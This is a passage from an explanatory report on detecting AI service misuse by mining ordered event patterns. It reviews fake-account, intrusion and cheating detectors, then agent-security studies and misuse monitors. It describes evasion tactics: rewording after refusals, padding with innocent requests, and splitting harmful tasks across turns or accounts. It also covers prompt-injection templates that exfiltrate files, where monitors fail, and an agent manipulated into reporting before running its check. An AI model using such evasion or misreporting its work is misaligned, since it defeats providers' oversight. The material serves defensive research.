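Let the minimum support be two sessions out of four. R, W and A each occur in three sessions and T in two, so all four symbols are frequent. PrefixSpan then finds the longer patterns as follows:

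1. To find patterns that begin with R, the program keeps only what comes after the first R in each session. This leaves W R W from session 1, W T from session 2 and A W R from session 3. Session 4 has no R and drops out.
2. It counts the symbols in these remainders. W occurs in all three and R in two, so R W has a support of three sessions and R R has a support of two. A and T occur in only one remainder each, so the program abandons R A and R T.
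3. To extend R W, it keeps what comes after the first W in each remainder, which leaves R W, T and R. Here R occurs twice, so R W R has a support of two sessions.
4. After R W R, only session 1 has anything left, a single W. The pattern R W R W therefore has a support of one session, which is too low.
5. The program tries to extend R R, finds nothing frequent, and repeats the procedure for patterns that begin with W, A and T.

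The remainders shrink with each step, and the program can store a pointer to a position in the original sequence instead of copying each remainder. Pei and colleagues tested PrefixSpan on synthetic data and on the clickstreams of 29,369 web customers, using a PC with 512 megabytes of memory. PrefixSpan was faster than the older programs in most cases. A large AI provider has far more data but also far more computing power, so speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

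A bigger problem is that misuse is rare, which makes the minimum support hard to set. Suppose a pattern occurs in all 50 misuse accounts at the invented provider and in none of its other 9,950 accounts. Its support would be only 0.5 percent, so a minimum of 1 percent would eliminate it. Lowering the minimum for the whole database would admit many patterns from ordinary use. It's better to mine the known misuse accounts separately, where the same pattern has a support of 100 percent.

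### How gaps and time windows change the result

Unlike MEME, the program used on the lecture clickstreams, basic PrefixSpan allows any number of extra events between those in a pattern. In the four sessions, R W R has a support of two only because session 3 counts even though an answered request interrupts the pattern. If the events had to be adjacent, the support would be one, and a user could escape detection by asking an innocent question between attempts.

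If a pattern allows unlimited gaps between events, busy accounts match almost any pattern. A company that sends 10,000 requests and has 1 percent of them refused gets 100 refusals. If two of its employees each reworded a request after a refusal, even months apart, the account would match the pattern R W R W (refusal, rewording, refusal, rewording).

The usual compromise is to set a time limit. Pei, Han and Wang, in *Mining Sequential Patterns with Constraints in Large Databases*, define one limit for the time between neighboring events and another for the time from the first event to the last. They list the gap limit as safe for ordinary pruning, but this is wrong for maximum gaps. Suppose a refusal (R), a reworded request (W) and another refusal (R) come five minutes apart. The full sequence meets a five-minute gap limit, but the two refusals alone don't, because they are ten minutes apart.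 A program that pruned R R would wrongly discard R W R too.

PrefixSpan can still extend patterns one event at a time under a gap limit, because removing the last event never widens a gap. However, it must track every occurrence of a pattern, because a reworded request may come hours after an account's first refusal but seconds after a later one.

Episode mining instead looks for patterns within time windows of a single event stream. An episode is a set of events that may be fully ordered, partly ordered or unordered. Mannila, Toivonen and Verkamo (1997), in *Discovery of Frequent Episodes in Event Sequences*, developed the method for telephone networks, where thousands of alarms a day arrive in one long stream with no natural division into sequences. The method slides a fixed-width window along the stream, one unit of time at a time, and calculates the share of windows in which an episode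 occurs.

Partially ordered episodes could suit campaigns in which several agents work in parallel. The agents might scan a network and test stolen passwords in either order, but they would do both before copying data. An episode still matches when unrelated events occur between its steps. Mannila and colleagues needed this because their stream merged alarms from several sources, and the combined log of a group of accounts would mix events in the same way.

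Frequent episodes can also yield warning rules. In one of the paper's illustrations, events A and B occur together in 4.2 percent of windows, and C follows them in 4.0 percent, so C follows A and B in the same window about 95 percent of the time (4.0 / 4.2). If C were data theft, a provider could act once it saw A and B. But the 95 percent would apply only to the kind of log that produced the rule. In a log of known intrusions, copying files after scanning a network may nearly always be theft, while in ordinary traffic it may usually be a backup.

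The share of windows containing an episode isn't a good measure for comparing accounts, because it gives more weight to events that are close together. With a 60-minute window that moves a minute at a time, two events one minute apart appear together in 59 windows, while two events 50 minutes apart appear together in only 10. One busy account could also supply most of the windows. An analyst can avoid both effects by counting an account once if the episode occurs in any of its windows.

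### Comparing misuse with ordinary use

Most of the patterns that occur frequently are no help in identifying misuse. Kinnebrew and colleagues describe an earlier set of records from 22 eighth-graders, in which over 1,000 patterns each occurred in at least 80 percent of the records when at most one extra action was allowed between neighboring actions of a pattern. The 80 percent minimum still excluded many patterns that could point to important strategies and were used by most pupils, but fewer than 80 percent. Lower minimums gave far too many patterns to examine.

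Their solution, differential sequence mining, finds patterns that occur more often in one group than in the other. The program mines each group separately and collects every pattern that reaches the minimum support in at least one of them. It then counts the non-overlapping occurrences of each pattern in each sequence and averages the counts within each group. It removes patterns whose averages don't clearly differ, using a t-test, which compares two averages in light of how much the individual values vary. Finally, it separates patterns frequent in only one group from those frequent in both, and ranks each set by the size of the difference.

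Average counts work well for pupils because they all spend a similar amount of time on the task, but AI accounts differ enormously in volume. If one ordinary customer's software repeats a pattern 5,000 times, the average for a group of 20 accounts is at least 250, even if the other 19 never show it. Comparing support is therefore safer for accounts.

If the misuse accounts mostly run agents and the ordinary accounts used for comparison mostly chat, the program will find patterns typical of agents. The analyst should select ordinary accounts that resemble the misuse accounts in product, volume and period, and include hired security testers if the aim is to detect intruders.

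Kinnebrew and colleagues deliberately do not correct for the number of patterns they test, because they use the t-test to select patterns for a researcher to interpret, and an occasional false lead does little harm. A provider that restricts accounts based on a pattern needs a stricter standard. If it tests 1,000 patterns, about 50 will pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. A strict correction divides the threshold by the number of patterns, which lowers it to 0.00005. Alternatively, the analyst could search for patterns in half of the data, choose a handful, and test only those on the other half. All of an actor's accounts would have to be in the same half, or a pattern could pass the test just because the same actor appears in both.

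### An invented example with 25 accounts

Suppose an analyst has 5 accounts that investigators have linked to misuse and 20 ordinary ones. The pattern is "refusal, reworded request, refusal, reworded request", with at most a few minutes between events.

| | Pattern present | Pattern absent | Support |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Misuse | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Ordinary | 2 | 18 | 10% |

The likelihood ratio is 80 / 10 = 8, so the pattern is eight times as common in the misuse accounts as in the ordinary ones. Four of the six accounts that show it are misuse accounts, but this fraction doesn't estimate the precision of a real detector, because it depends on the analyst's decision to collect one misuse account for every four ordinary ones.

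With so few accounts, the ratio itself is very uncertain. If one more ordinary account had shown the pattern, it would have been 5.3, and if one fewer had, it would have been 16. A standard approximation for the uncertainty works with the natural logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is

√(1/4 − 1/5 + 1/2 − 1/20) = √0.5 ≈ 0.71

A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which here means dividing and multiplying the ratio by about 4, so the interval runs from 2 to 32. At the low end, the pattern would be barely more informative than the speeding motif in the introductory networking course, which had a ratio of 1.8.

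Most of this uncertainty comes from the ordinary accounts, because only two of them show the pattern. Ordinary accounts are plentiful, so the analyst could check 2,000 of them to estimate their support precisely. The ratio would still be uncertain because there are only five misuse accounts. Four out of five is compatible with a true support of 28 to 99 percent, so if ordinary support stayed at 10 percent, the ratio could be from about 3 to 10.

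The pattern would pass a single significance test. If it were unrelated to misuse, the chance that at least four of the six accounts showing it would be misuse accounts is about 0.55 percent. But if the analyst had tried as few as ten patterns, it would fail the strict correction, which would require a chance below 0.5 percent. Even a pattern found in all five misuse accounts and none of the ordinary ones would fail that correction if the analyst had tried 2,700 patterns. If five of the 25 accounts show a pattern unrelated to misuse, the chance that they are exactly the five misuse accounts is 1 in 53,130. A sample of this size therefore couldn't support a broad search.

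All these calculations assume that the accounts are independent. If the four misuse accounts with the pattern belong to one person, they show only that person's habits, and the fifth account is the only evidence about anyone else.

Many harmless users would also produce the pattern. A nurse may have to explain twice why she is asking about drug doses, a novelist may tone down a murder scene until the model writes it, and a content moderator may struggle to get hateful posts translated. Someone writing in a second language may need several attempts to make an innocent question clear. Security testers and researchers who study refusals produce the pattern as part of their job. Some customers' software produces it automatically by adding a sentence about the purpose of the request and trying again.

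### Labels that record only the misuse already caught

The 80 percent support may also reflect how the provider found the five accounts. Suppose that 100 accounts belong to misuse campaigns and that 40 of them show the pattern. The provider's safeguards react to repeated refusals, so they catch 32 of the 40 accounts with the pattern but only 8 of the 60 without it. Support is then 80 percent among the caught accounts but 40 percent among all 100, and the true likelihood ratio is 4 instead of 8.

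An analyst who knew only about the caught accounts would expect a detector based on the pattern to have a recall of 80 percent. Its actual recall would be 40 percent, and it would find only 8 accounts that the provider had not already caught. The analyst would count the 60 uncaught accounts as ordinary, but they would barely change the 10 percent rate for ordinary accounts, which number in the thousands, so the bias would almost entirely affect the rate for misuse accounts.

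Retention rules can also bias the comparison between misuse and ordinary use. Anthropic's *Data retention policy* for the Claude app in Slack, a workplace chat program, allows the company to keep flagged conversations for up to two years and safety scores for up to seven. If a provider keeps flagged API traffic for years and deletes the rest after 30 days, its examples of misuse will be much older than its examples of ordinary use. An older model may have refused more requests from everyone, which would make refusals wrongly look like a sign of misuse. The provider also couldn't add a campaign that went unnoticed for a month to its examples, because the text would have been deleted. Where flags go only to the customer's staff, as in Anthropic's new arrangement, the provider may never learn which of them were correct.

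The best check would be to measure the pattern's support in misuse accounts that the provider found without using refusals or its own classifiers. Tips from other companies, victims' complaints and police inquiries could identify some. If support there were also close to 80 percent, the analyst could trust the figure more. These accounts would not be a fair sample of all misuse, however, because outsiders mostly notice campaigns that leave traces outside the service, such as published propaganda or a breached network.

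## Action sequences used against fake accounts, intruders and cheating students

Researchers have used event sequences to detect abuse since the 1990s, first in operating systems and later in social networks and online courses. Their detectors did well in tests, largely because of conditions that only partly hold for AI services.

### Fake accounts on a social network

*Clickstream User Behavior Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes a detector of fake accounts that they first published in 2013. They developed it on data from Renren, a Chinese social network similar to Facebook. Spammers ran fake accounts there to befriend real users, which gave them access to private information and an audience for spam. Renren supplied clickstreams from 2011 for 5,998 real users, whom its security team had checked, and for 9,994 fake accounts. It had banned the fake accounts at least a year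 earlier, and nobody had asked for them back.

Friend requests made up 41 percent of the fake accounts' clicks but only about 0.3 percent of the real users' clicks, and real users spent most of their clicks viewing photos. But both groups shared content and sent messages, the actions that deliver spam, at similar rates, so a limit on those actions would not have separated them.

To turn clicks into sequences, the researchers grouped 55 kinds of click into eight categories and sorted the gaps between clicks into five lengths, from under a second to over 1,000 seconds. Suppose a user sends a friend request (F), sends another four seconds later, and views a profile (P) 30 seconds after that. If *g₂* is a gap of 1 to 10 seconds and *g₃* a gap of 10 to 100 seconds, the sequence is F *g₂* F *g₃* P. A program then measures how frequently each run of one to five neighboring symbols, such as F *g₂*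 F, occurs in each user's sequence. The distance between two users is

*D* = √(½ Σ (*c₁ⱼ* − *c₂ⱼ*)²)

where *c₁ⱼ* and *c₂ⱼ* are the frequencies of run *j* in the two sequences. Two users who often do the same things in the same order and at the same pace are close together.

These distances define a similarity graph, in which each user is a point and a line joins each pair of users. The more similar two users are, the more weight their line has. A standard program divides the graph into about 100 clusters, keeping the total weight of the lines between clusters as low as possible, so similar users mostly end up in the same cluster.

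The detector still has to determine which clusters are fake. Wang and colleagues first did this with labels for every account in the graph, but a later version needs only a few hundred known real users. A cluster that contains at least one of them counts as normal, and all others as fake. The researchers avoided using known fake accounts because those would tie the detector to old attacks. With 500 known real users, the detector wrongly flagged 0.7 percent of real users. The researchers reported that it missed under 4 percent of fake accounts, about two percentage points more than the fully labeled version.

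This method could suit an AI provider, which can verify many of its customers but has confirmed few misuse campaigns. However, it assumes that honest users fall into a few groups. The detector flags an entire honest group if none of the known real users belongs to it. That could happen often on an AI service, where a small company may use a model in a way that no other customer does.

The detector also worked on short sequences, wrongly flagging under 1 percent of real users and missing under 3 percent of fake accounts. It wrongly flagged real users most often when limited to 50 clicks per account. Even quick detection allows some abuse, because fake accounts send an average of about 40 friend requests per 100 clicks.

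### Trials at Renren and LinkedIn

Most of these tests used about equal numbers of real and fake accounts, which makes the task easier than it would be on a real network. When the researchers reduced the share of fake accounts in the training data, the detector still wrongly flagged no more than 1.2 percent of real users, but it missed more of the fake ones.

In early 2013, Renren's security team ran the detector on a million randomly chosen users, and it flagged about 22,000. The company didn't disclose how many of these were fake. If the error rate of 0.7 percent held, roughly 7,000 of them, or about a third, were real people. The trial uncovered a new kind of attack, in which accounts advertised clothes and shoes with text embedded in photos. Renren's spam filters could not read the text, but the detector caught the accounts because they shared so many photos. A team at Renren then took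 over the code to build a version for regular use.

LinkedIn tested the detector on 40,000 users, 4,000 of whom it already suspected. The detector flagged about 1,700 of the suspects as likely fakes, along with 200 accounts that LinkedIn had not suspected. Many of the suspects it did not flag were borderline cases with an odd name, an unusual occupation or a suspicious link in the profile, none of which can be detected from clicks.

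Spammers could evade the detector by clicking like real users, but each account would then reach fewer people. Wang and colleagues looked at the most unusual real users in each normal cluster, since a fake account that behaved more strangely than these users would risk detection. Of these users, 99 percent made at most ten clicks a day on each of the main activities that spammers rely on, and most made fewer than two. Renren allowed 50 friend requests a day, so a spammer hiding this way would need many more accounts to reach the same number of people.

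The same would be true of AI misuse that depends on volume, such as the fabricated news from Bangladesh, but not of an intruder who needs a model's help with one difficult step.

### Groups that nobody had labeled

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used no labels in *Unsupervised Clickstream Clustering for User Behavior Analysis*. They analyzed 142 million events, about 135 million of them from nearly 100,000 users of Whisper, an anonymous messaging app, and the rest from the Renren accounts. Their program divides users into clusters and finds the runs of events that best distinguish each cluster from the others. It then divides the cluster again without those runs to find smaller differences.

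On Renren, one cluster contained 95 percent of the fake accounts and 0.74 percent of the real users. Its subgroups appeared to follow different strategies. The largest, with 4,064 accounts, averaged 25 friend requests a day. Another 899 accounts sent fewer than nine a day, possibly to avoid detection, and 1,348 mostly collected other people's profiles. A group of 129 accounts received unusually many friend requests, perhaps because a single owner was connecting fake accounts to each other.

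On Whisper, the program found 7,026 users who frequently blocked others in private chats, including 1,412 whom others frequently blocked in return. It also found a large group of inactive users. Of those in the group who still used the app occasionally, 17 percent stopped completely from one two-week period to the next, compared with 1.1 percent of users outside the group.

Clustering can therefore reveal behavior nobody was looking for, but it doesn't explain that behavior. To learn why some Whisper users blocked so many people, the researchers had to examine those users' public posts, which often contained sexual messages that probably attracted unwanted replies. An AI provider would likewise need the text of some conversations to find out what the users in a strange cluster were doing.

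The program also scales poorly because it compares every pair of users. Processing the Whisper data took 58 hours on nine servers. A hundred times as many users would mean 10,000 times as many pairs, which would take the same servers about 66 years. The researchers suggest clustering a sample of users and then assigning everyone else to the nearest cluster.

### Break-ins and system calls

A running program makes system calls, which are requests to the operating system to open files, read data or start other programs. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) tested in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* whether a break-in disturbs the usual order of these calls. Their method stores the short-range order of calls in normal runs of a program, then counts how often a new run departs from it, so it needs no examples of attacks.

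Suppose a normal run consists of eight calls:

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

The names stand for operations such as opening a file or loading it into memory. For each call, the method stores which calls came one, two and three places later. After "read", for example, it stores "mmap" at one place, "mmap" at two and "open" at three. Suppose a new run has "open" instead of the second "mmap". The new run contains 18 pairs of calls at most three places apart. Four of these pairs, including "read" with "open" two places later, are not in the store, so the mismatch rate is 22 percent.

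The researchers mainly studied sendmail, a program that delivers email. They sent 112 test messages designed to cover its normal uses. The messages produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 different pairs, and hardly any new pairs appeared after the first 3,000 calls. The table shows how later runs compared with normal ones, using windows of six calls. The researchers compared the attack on the printing program with normal printing, and everything else with normal sendmail runs.

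| Run | Mismatch rate |
|---|---:|
| Other programs, such as a web server | 4.8–32.1% |
| Break-in that adds text to a protected file | 4.1% |
| Break-in through an error log, four runs | 1.5–4.2% |
| Break-in through an old mail address | 0.3% |
| Attack on the printing program | 1.4% |
| Two failed break-ins | 0.4% and 1.7% |
| Accidental forwarding loop between two mailboxes | 1.8% |

Normal sendmail runs had no mismatches only because the researchers had added every mismatch from normal runs to the store, so they had no false positive rate to report. The forwarding loop was a configuration mistake, but it produced more mismatches than the attack on the printing program or the break-in through the old mail address, because the method detects unusual behavior whether or not anyone intended harm.

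*Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, 1998) measured false alarms in everyday use. The researchers recorded 2,766 print jobs on 77 computers at MIT over two weeks. They stored exact runs of ten system calls and raised an alarm when a new run differed from every stored run in enough positions. With a store built from 700 jobs, about one in 100 later jobs raised a false alarm, which amounted to two a day. Doubling the store to 1,400 jobs cut this to one a day. Some of the alarms came from real faults, such as a full disk, which an administrator would want to know about.

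The researchers had only one attack on the printing program, and they set the threshold so that the detector would barely catch it. The result doesn't show what share of attacks the detector would catch. If attacks are much rarer than one job in 100, nearly all the alarms will be false, a problem that the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson later analyzed for intrusion detection in general.

Hofmeyr and colleagues monitored programs instead of people because a program does a limited job in much the same way every day, while people do many different things and change their habits. Both programs and people use AI accounts. An account whose software only sorts invoices would be easy to profile, and if someone stole its key and used it to plan network attacks, the change would stand out. An account used by a person to chat about many topics would be much harder to profile, and so would one used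 by a general-purpose coding agent.

Each customer would probably need a separate profile. The researchers also recorded the printing program at the University of New Mexico, where it ran on the same operating system as at MIT. The two stores shared only 141 sequences of six calls, 29 percent of MIT's total and 40 percent of New Mexico's, though either store was still enough to detect the attack.

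A profile is useful only if the account has a period of honest use to learn from. Forrest and colleagues could create such a period by running sendmail themselves. When someone opens an AI account to misuse it, the campaign is the account's normal behavior from the first day, so a detector that compares the account with its own past would find nothing unusual.

The method also benefited because many break-ins exploited a flaw in a program and so made it take unusual steps. But an intruder who logged in with a stolen password would not disturb the program's normal sequence, and a careful attacker could try to imitate it.

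### Whether order adds anything to counts

Counting how often each event occurs is simpler than analyzing sequences, but sequences revealed more in two of the studies above. Hofmeyr and colleagues could detect the break-in through the old mail address only with runs of at least six calls, because all its shorter runs also occurred in normal use. A list of the program's calls would have missed it, although unusual frequencies might have exposed it. On Renren, the versions of the clustering method that used single clicks and ignored their order missed the most fake accounts.

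Wang and colleagues also trained a conventional classifier on 12 summary figures for each Renren account, such as the average number of clicks per session and the share of clicks in each category. The classifier had no information about the order of clicks, yet it wrongly flagged 0.8 percent of real users and missed only 0.13 percent of fake accounts. The researchers still preferred sequences, because the classifier needed thousands of labeled accounts and could learn only from attacks that Renren had already caught. Their results suggest that order matters most when labels are scarce, and summary figures may be enough for a provider with plenty of labels.

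Studies of computer logs have found less benefit from using the order of events. Wu, Li and Khomh (2024), in *What Information Contributes to Log-based Anomaly Detection?*, trained a transformer to find abnormal stretches in logs from a distributed file system and three supercomputers. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chat models, treats its input as an unordered collection unless it also receives each event's position, so they could test the same model with and without order.

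Without positions, the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1, was between 0.971 and 0.995. Adding positions changed the score by at most 0.006 and lowered it on one supercomputer's log. For another log, the printed precision and recall don't match the printed score and would imply a gain of about 0.03.

The choice of data may explain much of this. *A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets* (2023) examined six public data sets and found that most of their anomalies are not directly related to the order of events, and that simple methods detect them well. *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that the file system log contains 575,061 sessions but only 589 different combinations of event counts. Nearly every test session therefore has the same counts as some training session, and a detector can do well by memorizing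 those counts.

So we can't determine from these logs whether the order of actions would help detect misuse campaigns, in which one step often depends on the result of another. The logs show that a sequence model can easily get credit for information that was already in the counts, so a study of AI logs should report how well counts alone perform on the same accounts.

### Cheating with a second account

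Students have little reason to disguise how they watch lectures, but some cheat to get certificates. *Detecting and Preventing "Multiple-Account" Cheating in Massive Open Online Courses* (Northcutt, Ho and Chuang, 2015) describes a method that requires two accounts. The student guesses at a problem from a "harvester" account, clicks "show answer", and then submits the correct answer from a "master" account, which earns the certificate.

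Viewed separately, the harvester looks like a struggling student who gives up, and the master looks like a good student. The timing links them, because on problem after problem the master submits the right answer shortly after the harvester has seen it, often within seconds. An AI provider would similarly need to compare events across accounts if an actor divided a campaign among several of them.

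The researchers searched 115 Harvard and MIT courses with nearly 1.9 million enrollments. Even if all the courses had been the same size, this would give about 31 billion ways to pair one account as harvester with another as master in the same course. A coincidence that affected only one pair in a million would produce 31,000 false matches, so the researchers required each pair to pass five tests:

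1. The harvester almost always saw the answer before the master submitted it.
2. For 90 percent of the problems, the gap was under five minutes.
3. The master earned a certificate and the harvester did not.
4. The two accounts had shared an internet address at some point, either directly or through a chain of other accounts.
5. The address did not belong to a large group of accounts, such as those at a school or an internet café.

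For the first test, let *n* be the number of problems for which the harvester saw the answer and the master answered correctly, and let *x* be the number for which the harvester came first. The researchers estimated the underlying share π of problems in which the harvester comes first by

π ~ Beta(½ + *x*, ½ + *n* − *x*)

which is a probability distribution that narrows as *n* grows. A pair passed if the probability that π exceeded 0.9 was at least 90 percent. Twelve out of twelve gives a probability of about 89 percent, so even a perfect record on 12 problems fell just short. A rule like this would also be useful for AI accounts with short histories, because it automatically demands more evidence when there is little data.

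The search found 1,237 certificates that 657 users had apparently earned this way, about 0.8 percent of all certificates and 1.3 percent of those in the 69 affected courses. Of the 73 people with 20 or more certificates, 18 had used the method at least once.

Northcutt and colleagues had no confirmed cases to check these results against. They acknowledge that a child might click "show answer" while a parent worked through the same problems a few minutes behind. Three other findings make the overall estimate credible. Many of the paired accounts had similar usernames, 43 accounts had earned five or more certificates in this way, and in one course the search also found the accounts that had copied written answers from others. These findings can't prove that a particular student cheated, so a provider would need more evidence before banning accounts.

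The detector worked without labels because the cheating left two precisely timed events on the same numbered problem. Two AI accounts used in the same attack share no such number, so the provider would have to compare the text of their requests to discover that one was using the other's results. A student could also easily evade the detector by waiting ten minutes before submitting each answer, or by using a phone connection for the second account so that the two never shared an address.

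Changing the courses may be more effective than detection. Some science and mathematics courses withheld answers until after the deadline or gave each student problems with different numbers. In a typical course that did this for at least half of its problems, the cheating method accounted for 0.1 percent of certificates, compared with 1.2 percent in other courses in these subjects. The courses were not assigned at random, so other differences between them may have contributed. Withholding answers also removes the "show answer" clicks that the detector depends on, and neither figure would include students who switched to another way of cheating.

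## Tests on AI agents and findings from AI companies' logs

No published study appears to mine a working AI service's logs for ordered patterns of misuse, so most of the evidence comes from detectors tested on simulated traffic, where researchers know which parts are harmful. AI companies have described some of the accounts they banned but have not published the logs.

*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots takes shape, draws on WildChat, a public log of one million ChatGPT conversations shared with users' consent between April 2023 and May 2024. WildChat includes the full text, the user's approximate location and a scrambled network address, so an analyst can follow a user over time. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses a larger version of the log to track how users' purposes and topics change. In that version, 39 percent of conversations share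 their first 500 characters with at least 99 others, which suggests that software sent them. A program mining this log for frequent patterns would probably first find those produced by a few automated users.

These logs don't show who was running a misuse campaign. Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, found no public data set of AI usage that labels adversarial users. Lee explains that providers are unlikely to release one because it would reveal how much misuse got through, expose the provider to legal trouble, and show adversaries which behavior gets them caught.

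### A simulated log with imperfect labels

Lee therefore simulated the usage log of an invented AI provider. The simulation creates campaigns with different aims, operators and levels of skill, then generates each account's sessions day by day. In some campaigns, the accounts behave like ordinary customers at first. When the provider suspends some of a skilled operator's accounts, the operator moves the work to the others.

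Lee then trained XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees, to classify each session as harmless or adversarial. Its inputs included the number of requests, the time between them, refusals, and totals for the account over the previous seven days. Lee scored the same detector against three sets of labels, each time with a cutoff that flagged 1 percent of the sessions labeled harmless:

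| Labels used for scoring | Sessions labeled adversarial | Recall | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The truth, known from the simulation | 3.22% | 99.3% | 76.7% |
| Investigators' verdicts, which arrive late and cover only some cases | 0.70% | 80.1% | 36.0% |
| Everyday labels, with delays and mistakes | 1.47% | 37.9% | 36.0% |

A real provider never has the labels in the top row. With everyday labels, it would conclude that the detector misses most misuse, even though the detector misses almost none in this simulation. Some apparent false alarms would be adversaries nobody had caught yet. A provider with poor labels could therefore reject a good detector.

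Lee chose the behavior of every kind of account by hand and acknowledges that the simulated task is easier than the real one, so the 99.3 percent probably overstates how well the detector would work on real accounts. The detector also did badly at identifying some of the most relevant types of misuse. Lee measured this by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. The detector scored 0.88 for attempts to get around a model's safeguards, but 0.25 for harmful uses such as extortion and malware, and 0.01 for the use of agents as an attack platform. Lee suggests that these types had too few examples or that the inputs didn't capture what distinguishes them.

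The weekly totals show whether refusals are increasing, but not what an account did between refusals. Lee's test therefore supports looking at an account's history, but it doesn't examine the order of events.

### Signals that build up over several turns

Payment companies usually judge a purchase partly by how many purchases the customer has just made and whether the recipient or device is new. *A Fraud-Detection-Inspired Framework for LLM Agents Security* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to AI agents. Its detector scores the interaction after each turn, before the agent carries out its next action, so it can block an action that would complete an attack.

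The dataset contained 12,000 interactions generated from templates, of which 2,400 were kept for the final test, half of them adversarial. The attacks followed four templates. In the first, the agent reads a sensitive file and then emails it to an outsider. In the second, the agent runs harmless web searches before reading and sending the file. In the third, the agent moves step by step from low-risk tools to high-risk ones. In the fourth, the agent reads several sensitive files in quick succession before sending anything.

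An XGBoost classifier used 42 features in five groups, covering the current prompt, the session's history, the proposed tool, the surrounding content, and changes across turns. The cross-turn group included the share of the last three turns that used a high-risk tool, whether an email recipient was new, and the number of turns between reading a sensitive file and sending something out.

The full detector had an AUC of 0.97, where guessing would score 0.5. Its precision was 0.90 and its recall 0.66. These figures count every turn as a separate case, including the early turns of an attack, before anything suspicious has happened. One flag in time is enough to stop an attack, and by that measure the detector stopped 92 percent of attacks.

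A classifier that saw only the current prompt found 15 percent of the adversarial cases, and one that saw the last three turns found 55 percent. Both had a precision of at least 0.99, so the full detector's higher recall came with more false alarms. AUC gives a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on the cutoff, and by that measure the full detector was only slightly better, at 0.97 compared with 0.94 for the three-turn classifier. But the full detector needed much less computation, taking 4.6 milliseconds per case on an ordinary processor, compared with 43 milliseconds on a graphics processor for the text classifiers.

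Yu and colleagues also trained the detector on subsets of the features. The full detector's scores reported with these tests differ slightly from those in the paper's main comparison.

| Features used | AUC | F1 | Attacks stopped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All 42 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 94% |
| Cross-turn only | 0.91 | 0.76 | 87% |
| Session history only | 0.86 | 0.74 | 86% |
| Current prompt only | 0.81 | 0.57 | 62% |
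| All except cross-turn | 0.92 | 0.68 | 76% |
| All except session history | 0.96 | 0.65 | 86% |

The 11 cross-turn features alone did nearly as well as all 42, and Yu and colleagues conclude that the cross-turn features matter most. Removing them did reduce the share of attacks stopped more than removing any other group, but removing the session-history features reduced F1 more. The session-history features are mostly simple summaries, such as the number of retries and denied actions, and alone they stopped almost as many attacks as the cross-turn features. As with the fake accounts on Renren, counts already contained much of the useful information.

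The bigger problem is that the templates spread the signal across turns by design, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge when explaining why single-turn classifiers failed. Several features also closely match a template. For example, one feature measures the gap between reading a file and sending something out, and one template is an attack that reads a file and emails it. The experiment shows that a small, fast classifier can recover patterns that its designers built into the data, but not whether real attackers leave the same patterns or whether a mining program would find them without predefined features. The precision of 0.90 also comes from a test in which half of the interactions were attacks, and it would be far lower in a service where misuse is rare.

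### Agents that perform steps in the wrong order

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested order more directly in *TraceAegis*. Their program uses normal runs to learn the order in which an agent calls its tools. It groups the tools into levels that must follow a fixed order, though tools on the same level can be called in any order. It then cuts each run into short sequences, and a language model summarizes the conditions under which each sequence normally occurs.

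One test agent directs patients to hospital departments. It normally looks up the symptoms, analyzes the patient's description and then consults a department. If the agent consults a department first, the detection program flags an unfamiliar sequence. If the agent follows the usual order but sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, the program flags a familiar sequence under the wrong conditions.

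The researchers created 150 abnormal runs of each kind for this agent. When the language model DeepSeek-V3 judged the runs without the learned sequences, it caught 120 of the unfamiliar sequences and 113 of the misplaced ones. With them, it caught 141 and 148. The printed scores imply about 10 false alarms in 300 normal runs, or 3 percent. The result depended heavily on the language model. With Gemma 3, a smaller model, more than a third of the normal runs set off false alarms.

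Liu and colleagues also tested the program on an agent that a technology company uses to find security flaws. The company's testers tampered with the agent's work, for example by making it write its report before running the check that the report was supposed to describe. The program caught 132 of 140 manipulations (94 percent).

This is good evidence that the order of tool calls can expose an agent that has strayed from its task. But both the hospital agent and the company's agent do one job by a fixed procedure, much like the printing program that Hofmeyr and colleagues monitored in the 1990s. The method also protects an agent's owner from outsiders who hijack the agent. In a misuse campaign, the owner is usually the one misusing the agent, so the runs treated as normal would be part of the attack.

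### Monitors that read the whole conversation

Another approach is to have a second language model, called a monitor, rate how suspicious a conversation is. The monitor can identify the purpose of each step, but it needs the conversation's text.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared 17 versions of misuse monitors on about 6,200 simulated conversations between users and agents. In one set, the user splits a harmful task into requests that look innocent separately. Each monitor could flag at most 10 percent of harmless conversations. A monitor that saw only the agent's latest message caught 78 percent of the harmful conversations, and one that saw the whole conversation so far caught 96 percent.

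The benchmark also includes prompts that Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues published in 2025 for lightweight sequential monitors, which reassess the conversation after each new message. The standard prompt caught 94 percent of the split tasks, and a version that asks for step-by-step reasoning caught 95 percent. The test favored these prompts because Pramod and colleagues built the conversations from tasks that Chen's group had collected.

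The same prompts failed on prompt injection, in which a malicious instruction reaches the agent through an email or another tool result. With the standard prompt, the false positive rate never fell below 86 percent, and with the step-by-step version, the monitor caught only 22 percent of the attacks. Under both prompts, the monitor judges what users and tools have written, but the harmful decision appears in the agent's response. When Pramod and colleagues had a monitor judge the agent's actions instead, it caught over 99 percent of the injections and still 94 percent of the split tasks.

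Detecting that a conversation is harmful is easier than locating the harm within it. The researchers defined a window from the agent's first harmful step to the action that completes the harmful task. On split tasks, the best monitor's first flag fell in this window in only half of the conversations, and most of the others came too early. Early flags often followed a preparatory step, so they weren't always mistakes, but in one of the 21 early flags the researchers inspected, nothing harmful had happened yet.

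In one test, Pramod and colleagues changed the conversations so that the agent refused at the point where it would first have done something harmful. With most models, monitors that judged actions still flagged 28 to 48 percent of these conversations. The researchers count these flags as errors, but a provider looking for misuse campaigns might want some of them, because the user did try to get harmful help and may try again from another account.

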